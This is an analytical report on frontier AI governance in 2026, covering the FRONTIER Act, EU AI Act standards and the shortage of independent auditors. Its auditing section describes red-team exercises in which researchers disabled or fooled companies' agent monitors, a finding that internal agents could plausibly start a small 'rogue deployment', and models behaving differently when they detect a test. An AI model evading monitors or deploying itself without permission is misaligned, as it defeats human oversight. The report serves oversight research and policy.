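The United States has no federal law on frontier models. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year override.

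In July the sponsors took the part on frontier models out of the larger draft and introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its requirements include independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm counted 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, up from five at the start.

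Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 had not passed by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Trahan is already rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

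Democrats will control the committees, but they can't pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If President Trump vetoed the law, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, about 30 more House members and 11 more senators than the Democrats have. Crowell & Moring expect the divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain, and the vote counts support that view. There are also many competing bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, while Representative Ted Lieu wants to require that AI systems can be shut down. Wiener won a seat in the House in November and has proposed national safety standards with independent verification.

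The hardest disagreement is over how a federal law should treat state laws. The technology industry wants one set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue that the trade group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so it depends heavily on his assumptions. The worry about fragmentation is better supported, since state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, although most of those laws have nothing to do with frontier models.

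Opponents reply that a federal law overriding state laws could leave people less protected than they are now. They have won most of the votes so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to get the same result without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws they found "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides any state AI law that conflicts with it.

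Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that only Congress can cancel a state's law, not the president or the Federal Trade Commission. This is surely right about the president, since an executive order binds federal officials and not state legislatures. Yet the administration has influenced states without winning in court. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate to oppose HB 286, a Republican's bill on frontier AI, calling it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

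Section 9(b) of the July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this into a federal minimum, known as floor preemption. A state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal law and be preempted if it protected them less. It can be hard to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law required yearly audits but allowed 15 days to report an incident, while a state law required no audits but required the report within 72 hours. A court could compare the two laws as wholes or provision by provision, and might well reach different answers. Companies would be unsure of their duties until a court ruled.

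### Where the time went, and what speed cost

Later laws were narrower than the EU's, borrowed from one another and had more support from companies. In California, narrower duties than SB 1047's and an endorsement from Anthropic made it easier for SB 53 to get the governor's signature, but they do not seem to have shortened the debate. SB 1047, which was also narrower than the EU's law but opposed by most large developers, passed the legislature in six months, slightly faster than SB 53. California's legislature works to fixed deadlines each year, so a bill usually passes within months or fails.

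Copying other laws also had mixed effects. Utah's HB 286 used California's figures of 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue and 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold. By reusing figures, legislators avoid a technical argument and let a company comply with several laws at once. But in New York, adopting California's approach also delayed the law. The version that passed in June 2025 would have taken effect about three months after signature, around March 2026, but the compromise moved the date to January 2027.

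Company support matters most where a single official can stop a bill. Newsom knew about the companies' objections when he vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul heard from companies for months before she signed the RAISE Act. Federal politicians may find it easier to vote for audits now that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. But OpenAI's support may not be enough. HB 286 was narrow and based on rules that companies already had to follow in California, but it failed because the White House objected.

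To get these signatures, legislators mostly gave up duties that an outsider could check or enforce. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California dropped the shutdown requirement, the independent audits and the special right to sue over catastrophes. New York dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first breach and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the heaviest duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million.

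The remaining duties are still worth having. Before SB 53, a developer could publish a safety framework and then abandon it without breaking any AI-specific law. Now California can take the company to court. A transparency law can also make it easier to pass an audit law later. But companies write their own frameworks and decide how demanding they are, so a law of this kind mainly punishes them for breaking promises they chose to make. Whether stricter rules follow will depend largely on whether Illinois and Congress carry out their plans for audits.

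### Is passage a good measure of progress?

A law's passage is easy to date but may achieve nothing, which is a weakness of this whole comparison. Colorado is the clearest case. In May 2024 it became the first state to enact a broad AI law. Two years later, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over that law, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to the public. No court had ruled on the suits, and the original law's main duties had never taken effect. Scoring states by passage would have put Colorado ahead of California for two years.

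The objection is right about passage taken alone, so the table has four later dates. It also applies, less strongly, to those dates. South Korea's duties have bound developers since January 2026, but so far without the risk of a fine. Europe offers a better test of whether developers comply when there is no penalty. A year after developers of general-purpose models had to publish summaries of their training data, more than 30 companies had neither done so nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. Some may not have been required to publish yet, since older models have until August 2027, but the number suggests that compliance is incomplete when a duty carries no penalty.

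Still, passing a law fixes dates that officials and companies plan around, and without them neither would have much reason to prepare. Mätzler, who dealt with the AI Office on developers' behalf during the year before it could issue fines, describes its approach then as very cooperative. That year gave developers time to write their documentation, appoint a representative in the EU and decide whether to sign the code of practice. By the end of 2026, the Office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

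A more demanding measure is how long a law takes to make a company hand over something it would not have given voluntarily. The EU may have reached that point in autumn 2026. Constantin cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The American centre could only have asked again. By this measure, the EU took about 64 months from the law's proposal, assuming the formal replies contained more than the voluntary ones. The Commission has not said whether they did.

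## Why are technical standards behind the laws?

Laws on technical products usually state a goal and leave the details to a standard. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report, gives the example of toys. The law can require a toy to be safe, and the standard lists the tests. In one European test, a toy meant for very young children fails if a loose part fits inside a small cylinder about as wide as a child's throat. Any manufacturer or inspector who repeats the test gets the same answer. There is no agreed equivalent yet for testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

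About 3,650 of Europe's roughly 27,000 standards are harmonised. Following a harmonised standard is optional, but a company that uses another method loses the presumption of compliance and has to prove that its method meets the law's requirements.

### How committees write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards, and the committees CEN and CENELEC publish European ones. In each pair, the first covers general subjects and the second covers electrical ones. Their members are national standards bodies, which appoint the experts who draft the standards. All four organisations follow similar steps to develop a standard.

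1. **Proposal.** A member asks for a new standard, or the European Commission requests one to support an EU law. At ISO and IEC, members usually vote for 12 weeks on whether to start.
2. **Working draft.** A group of experts writes the text and revises it until they reach consensus. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but no important interest should still be firmly opposed on a matter of substance. This often takes a year or two and can take much longer.
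3. **Enquiry.** National members collect public comments on the draft and vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. The experts then have to deal with the comments, which can run to hundreds of entries.
4. **Formal vote.** Members accept or reject the final text within about eight weeks. Committees can sometimes skip this step if the enquiry went well.
5. **Publication.** The organisation issues the standard. Members of CEN and CENELEC must also adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.
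6. **Citation in EU law.** The Commission checks a harmonised standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance begins only then.

ISO generally aims to finish a standard within three years. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that a European standard takes six years on average, according to the Commission. The voting periods above add up to 32 weeks, about a tenth of those six years. Most of the time therefore goes into writing drafts, settling disagreements and making corrections, so shorter votes would save little time.

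According to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian news report, China's market regulator announced on 24 November 2026 that the EU had adopted an international standard on AI data quality written under Chinese leadership. The regulator expects the standard to be an important basis for assessing compliance with European requirements. But companies that follow it would gain a presumption of compliance only if the Commission also cited it.

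### Forty-one months to the first AI standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates the Commission's formal request for standards to 22 May 2023. The Act's final text came 14 months later, so the committee's experts started work on requirements that legislators were still negotiating.

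The request concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It covered subjects including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The original deadline was April 2025. After JTC 21 missed it, the Commission updated the request in June and extended the deadline to August, according to the European Parliament. JTC 21 missed that deadline too.

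In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that they had found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. Committees normally settle such matters much earlier. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that had a small group finish the most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to go straight to publication after a successful enquiry.

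The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, arrived a year later. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was 41 months after the first request and 18 months after the original deadline. The Parliament's timeline lists the other standards as still in development.

EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its AI systems. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that companies that implement the standard are presumed to comply with the Act's quality management requirements (Article 17). They still have no harmonised standard for showing that a system is accurate enough or that people can oversee it properly.

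Standards for frontier developers are even further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. If it requested one in December 2026 and the committee took another 41 months, the first standard would arrive in May 2030.

### The 2026 amendment

EU legislators responded to the missing standards by postponing the duties. Under the original Act, rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing would have applied from August 2026, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The amendment took effect eight months later, so postponing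 the duties was much quicker than writing the standards.

The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and The Legal 500 therefore warns companies not to plan on another extension. Fixed dates prevent a slow committee from postponing the law indefinitely, but the duties could begin while some standards are still missing.

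Late standards were one reason for the amendment. Another was that member states were late in setting up their national authorities. Mondaq adds that too few bodies had credible AI expertise to certify products. It considers the delay defensible if the EU uses the time to build what enforcement needs.

### Does the delay serve industry?

Some critics think the delay will do lasting damage because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, pointing out that a hiring system launched before December 2027 may stay outside the rules indefinitely unless its maker substantially changes it. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2030 in any case.

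Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, warns that this exemption rewards companies for launching their riskiest products early, since those carry the heaviest duties. The Legal 500 notes that the exemption works by type and model, so a company could apparently keep selling new copies of an unchanged system after the deadline.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares that a large share of the high-risk systems launched before December 2027 will never have to comply. His group's analysis with LobbyControl found that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with NGOs. Those figures show who had access to officials, but not that lobbying delayed the standards. Late standards also hurt companies that want legal certainty, but firms with products ready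 to sell gain from the exemption, whether or not anyone intended it.

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

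The Commission replied in February 2026 that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and advisers, but they don't draft the standards, and the Commission cannot interfere with technical content that meets the law's requirements. It also defended industry's role, saying that companies have much of the necessary expertise and will be the main users of the standards. A 2025 questionnaire found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

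The questionnaire is weaker evidence than it looks, because an "independent" expert might be a consultant with industry clients and a count doesn't show who wrote the text. Outsiders can't check either point. The Commission said it held no record of the experts' affiliations, and the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each person.

The two sides also disagree about the law. The EU's highest court has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public must have access to them. The Commission answers that this applies only after citation, and that releasing drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's reading of the rulings is reasonable, but experts settle most of the content before citation. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry. After citation, the Act's critics would need the Parliament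 or a member state to lodge a formal objection.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the complaint and on 27 November 2026 asked the Commission to make the bodies that write the standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to act. Her request came 16 months after the complaint, and by then JTC 21 had finished its first standard under the old practices. Publishing a list of affiliations would take the committee very little time, but publishing every draft and set of minutes might slow it down, because members may be less willing to compromise in public.

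The Commission could also have relied less on the committee, because Article 41 of the Act lets it write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it said that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It is therefore harder to blame the postponement entirely on JTC 21. However, Commission officials would have had to solve the same technical problems with less help from the companies that would use the specifications.

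### Faster substitutes

Governments and companies have written several other documents while the committees work. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, 18 months after first asking for public comments. It has four functions, which are govern (decide who is responsible for AI risks), map (identify the risks), measure (assess them) and manage (act on the results). The framework is voluntary and sets no pass marks, which made agreement easier. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risks.

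ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An accredited outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A certificate shows that the company has a process for managing risks, but not that a particular model is safe.

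The Commission considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance with Article 17 but decided against it. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their definitions of risk and the purposes of their management systems. ISO's management standards mainly cover how uncertainty affects an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act covers harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage its legal and commercial risks well and still put job applicants at a disadvantage. The Commission's decision was therefore probably right, but it meant JTC 21 had to write a separate European standard, which came out almost three years after the international one.

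For frontier models, the most important substitute for technical standards is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote three drafts, collecting comments on each. They finished the code on 10 July 2025, a little more than nine months after drafting began but still ten weeks past the Act's deadline of 2 May.

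The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for developers of the most capable models. The roughly two dozen early signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code is a recognised way to show compliance, but it does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* describes a separate inquiry, opened in February 2026, into whether the code matches the Commission's guidelines. The Ombudswoman also asked the Commission how it would decide whether to adopt the code through a formal act giving it "general validity" across the EU.

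The fast drafting also left a lot to interpret. One commitment in the code requires a company to assign four jobs for managing serious risks: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret this one commitment and gives companies a checklist. It came out in October, 15 months after the code.

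Developers' own safety frameworks are the quickest to produce, because a company can write one on its own. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks within eight months. These documents typically name dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do if a model acquires them.

A company can also weaken its framework without consulting anybody. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped this pledge from its policy. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change has a serious argument behind it, since a pause by one company could let a less careful rival get ahead. But if several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so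 a rule like this would not make any of them stop.

California's SB 53, which holds large developers to their published frameworks, was already in force when Anthropic made the change. But the law lets developers revise a framework if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. A technical standard would be harder to weaken, because one company can't rewrite it alone.

### What would more time cure?

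Standards for AI are late partly because the procedure is slow and partly because the science of measuring AI is immature. EN 18286, which covers quality management, shows that JTC 21 can finish a standard when the subject is well understood. Other industries have long practiced quality management, and a committee can describe good procedures without knowing how to measure an AI model. The hardest remaining subjects, such as accuracy and robustness, depend more on measurement.

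A faster procedure would help. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), the changes include binding deadlines and requests to standards bodies other than the three official European ones. The Brussels Times adds that companies could use interim results to support their compliance before a standard is complete. The Parliament and member states still have to approve the plan. Even four years is a long time for frontier AI, longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the first AI standard's citation.

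The code of practice was written more than four times as fast as JTC 21's first standard, mainly because independent chairs could decide on the wording without a vote of national bodies. But it could not include tests that nobody had invented, and a committee with six years to work would have had the same problem. The code therefore leaves developers of the most capable models to define their own levels of risk and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

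Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should include tests that others can reproduce. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be hard to reproduce, because the result would depend on the questions, the tools the model could use and how hard the testers tried to get round its safeguards. A low score could mean that the model is safe or that the testers gave up too soon. Scores are even harder to interpret when models behave differently because they detect a test. The committee writing the standard would also have to choose a pass mark, which requires a judgement about how much extra risk society should accept.

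One more year would mostly help committees complete the formal steps for standards already in draft. JTC 21 could plausibly finish several more standards for high-risk systems by late 2027. The extra time would do little for frontier models unless the Commission requests a harmonised standard for them, because no committee is working towards one.

Progress in measurement depends less on how much time passes than on the number of researchers, their funding and their access to models. Testers would make more progress in a year when developers slowed down than in an ordinary year, because they could study a model properly before its successor replaced it.

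Some standards for frontier AI could be written now, without better science. For example, a committee could specify how developers should report a dangerous-capability test, including the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the hours the testers spent. Such a standard would let outsiders repeat the test and compare results across companies, though it would not settle whether a model was safe.

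## Are there enough qualified auditors?

A standard for reporting tests is useful only if people outside the company can repeat the tests, and few people can. METR, one of the most prominent independent evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. By a rough estimate, there are enough auditors to check once a year whether the largest developers follow their own safety plans, but only a little over a third of the number needed to test every major model properly and look inside the companies as well.

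### What an audit examines

Auditors of frontier AI look at what a model can do, whether the developer's safeguards work, and whether the company follows its own procedures. Each task requires a different kind of access.

Evaluators typically measure a model's capabilities by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. A model may refuse questions it could answer, so tests for dangerous knowledge work best on a version without the usual refusals.

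Evaluators also need time. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model. It reduced the scope of the assessment and ended up with four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

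To test safeguards, an auditor needs the exact configuration that customers will use. The British institute didn't get this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that they worked.

Companies also use software to monitor their own AI agents for misbehaviour. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Monitors can read much of an AI model's reasoning, so current models would find it very hard to evade them in the same way.

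The widest audit so far is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' step-by-step reasoning and review unpublished information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This conclusion has fewer caveats than METR's earlier ones, which METR attributes to the depth of its access.

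An audit of procedures compares what a company promised with what it did. The auditor needs internal documents, incident logs and employees who can speak freely. Accountants and consultants could learn much of this work quickly. Far fewer people can judge whether a model is hiding an ability or whether a safeguard would survive a skilled attack.

### Who the auditors are

TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR had 20 employees in March 2024. CNBC (2026) reported fewer than 50 in October 2026. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, who would do most of the work on an audit.

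The figures that make METR's funding appear to have grown much faster than its staff are not directly comparable. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which CNBC compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from a tax filing, while donors may pay their commitments over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative in October 2024, more than all the contributions METR reported for that year. If the $71 million has to last three years, that is about $24 million a year, less than twice METR's 2024 contributions.

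Even so, METR has raised far more than it asked for. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three areas of work in 2026, or $15 million in total. Other evaluators may also benefit from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Only part of this money will go to evaluators.

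In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, Barnes described people as the main bottleneck. METR competes for researchers with the companies it assesses, and their pay has risen steeply. Money helps, but it can't immediately increase the number of experienced people.

The other specialist groups include Apollo Research, which studies whether models might covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for audits. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, launched it in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding paper, with 47 co-authors, defined four levels of assurance and argued that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

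Commercial firms can grow faster. Vals AI went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, its chief executive told CNBC, and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But its benchmarks measure how well models do industry-specific tasks, so most of this growth adds little to the number of people who can test for dangerous abilities. Accenture, the consulting firm that owns the AI business Faculty, has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, but few of them specialize in AI safety.

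The pool of experienced people is small too, and many of them work for the companies that need auditing. For *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint commissioned an estimate from the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low but wouldn't supply their own.

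### How many auditors does the world need?

Few laws require audits yet. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require them for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. MINT Research notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice already have to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The FRONTIER Act would extend audits nationwide if Congress passed it.

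The table estimates the work of auditing one developer thoroughly for a year. It counts an auditor-year as 44 working weeks of five days.

| Work at one developer | Assumption | Auditor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | Four major releases a year, each tested by three specialist teams of three people for 20 business days | 3.3 |
| Attacking safeguards and monitors | Two people for three weeks, twice a year | 0.3 |
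| Assessment from inside the company | Six people for four months | 2.0 |
| Checking procedures | Four people for ten weeks | 0.9 |
| Designing tests, writing up and checking results | As much time as all of the above | 6.5 |
| Total | | 13 |

Some of these assumptions have a basis in practice. The 20 days come from AEF-1. In October 2026 one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. The assumption of six people for four months matches Apollo's team at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's 11-week study of Anthropic took four researchers, which is one auditor-year, so a smaller team might be enough. The number of releases, the time for checking procedures and the doubling for preparation are guesses.

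If eight developers need this treatment, the world needs about 100 auditor-years annually. Suppose there are four specialist groups besides METR, with on average half as many technical staff, and that everyone spends half their time on audits and the rest on research. Together with METR, they would have 75 people and supply just under 40 auditor-years annually.

The shortage depends heavily on what counts as an audit. If the law required only the check on procedures, eight developers would need about 15 auditor-years, including preparation time, and existing groups could supply that. If each developer had a team of six inside it all year, the total would rise to about 170. Government institutes could do some of the testing, and AI might eventually do much of the routine work, though METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its trial useful.

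METR's staff has grown by roughly 40 percent a year since March 2024. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would reach 100 auditor-years around the end of 2029, nearly two years after the Illinois duty begins. If it doubled every year, it would get there by mid-2028. Either way, the groups would need about 130 more people, equal to a third of the safety staff that Glass.ai found at the four companies. Hiring them from those companies might improve the audits, but it would leave fewer people making the models safe.

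The existing work is also unevenly spread. Between March and early November 2026, METR's list of updates included eight evaluations or reviews that each covered one company's models or safety work, six for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the joint risk report, but developers that don't cooperate get little scrutiny.

### From pledge to contract

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. At the end of the month, the voluntary White House accord encouraged every signatory to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

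Anthropic acted within days, choosing Faculty to test safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. But Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products, so an unfavourable report could hurt Accenture's business. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention this conflict of interest.

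OpenAI did not announce agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce until 16 November. In the meantime, it fired three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, auditors will find it harder to learn what is happening inside the company.

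ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each group will do. Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its job is closer to consulting than to auditing.

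Depending on the evaluation, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training). But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

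OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers Altman's pledge unfulfilled. Mowshowitz is right about the pledge, since hardly any employee has to ask permission to talk to most colleagues. The agreements are still a large improvement on four business days of access to a finished model, and the assessors may find things that an outside test would miss.

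### Who pays, and who may publish

Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly. In a September blog post quoted by CNBC, it said it was doing so because the work is important and urgent, but that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products. It acknowledged in one report that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

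Depending on a company for access can compromise an auditor almost as much as depending on it for money. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*) that evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Brundage and Barnes both came from OpenAI, and a field this small will keep recruiting from the companies it examines. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. Such rules can limit conflicts of interest, but they also shrink the pool of available people.

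*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each developer pay 0.05 percent of its AI capital spending into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. For the top companies at the time, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. If an auditor-year costs $1 million including computing, which is a guess, two companies paying $50 million each would cover all 100 auditor-years. A company would no longer pay its auditor directly, but it would still control the auditor's access. The plan would also rotate assessors after a set period so that none became too close to one company.

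Publication is a harder problem because some secrecy is legitimate. A report that described a working attack on a company's monitors would help attackers. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions. Readers still depend on the company's choices about what to disclose, as Anthropic's redactions of the 11-week study showed. One solution would be to give the unredacted report to a regulator with the power to act on it, but American evaluators have no such regulator.

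More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to leave evaluators full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as their own safety employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. As long as audits are voluntary, a company can go without one, which weakens the leverage that auditors ought to gain from being in short supply.

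### Would licences keep auditors honest?

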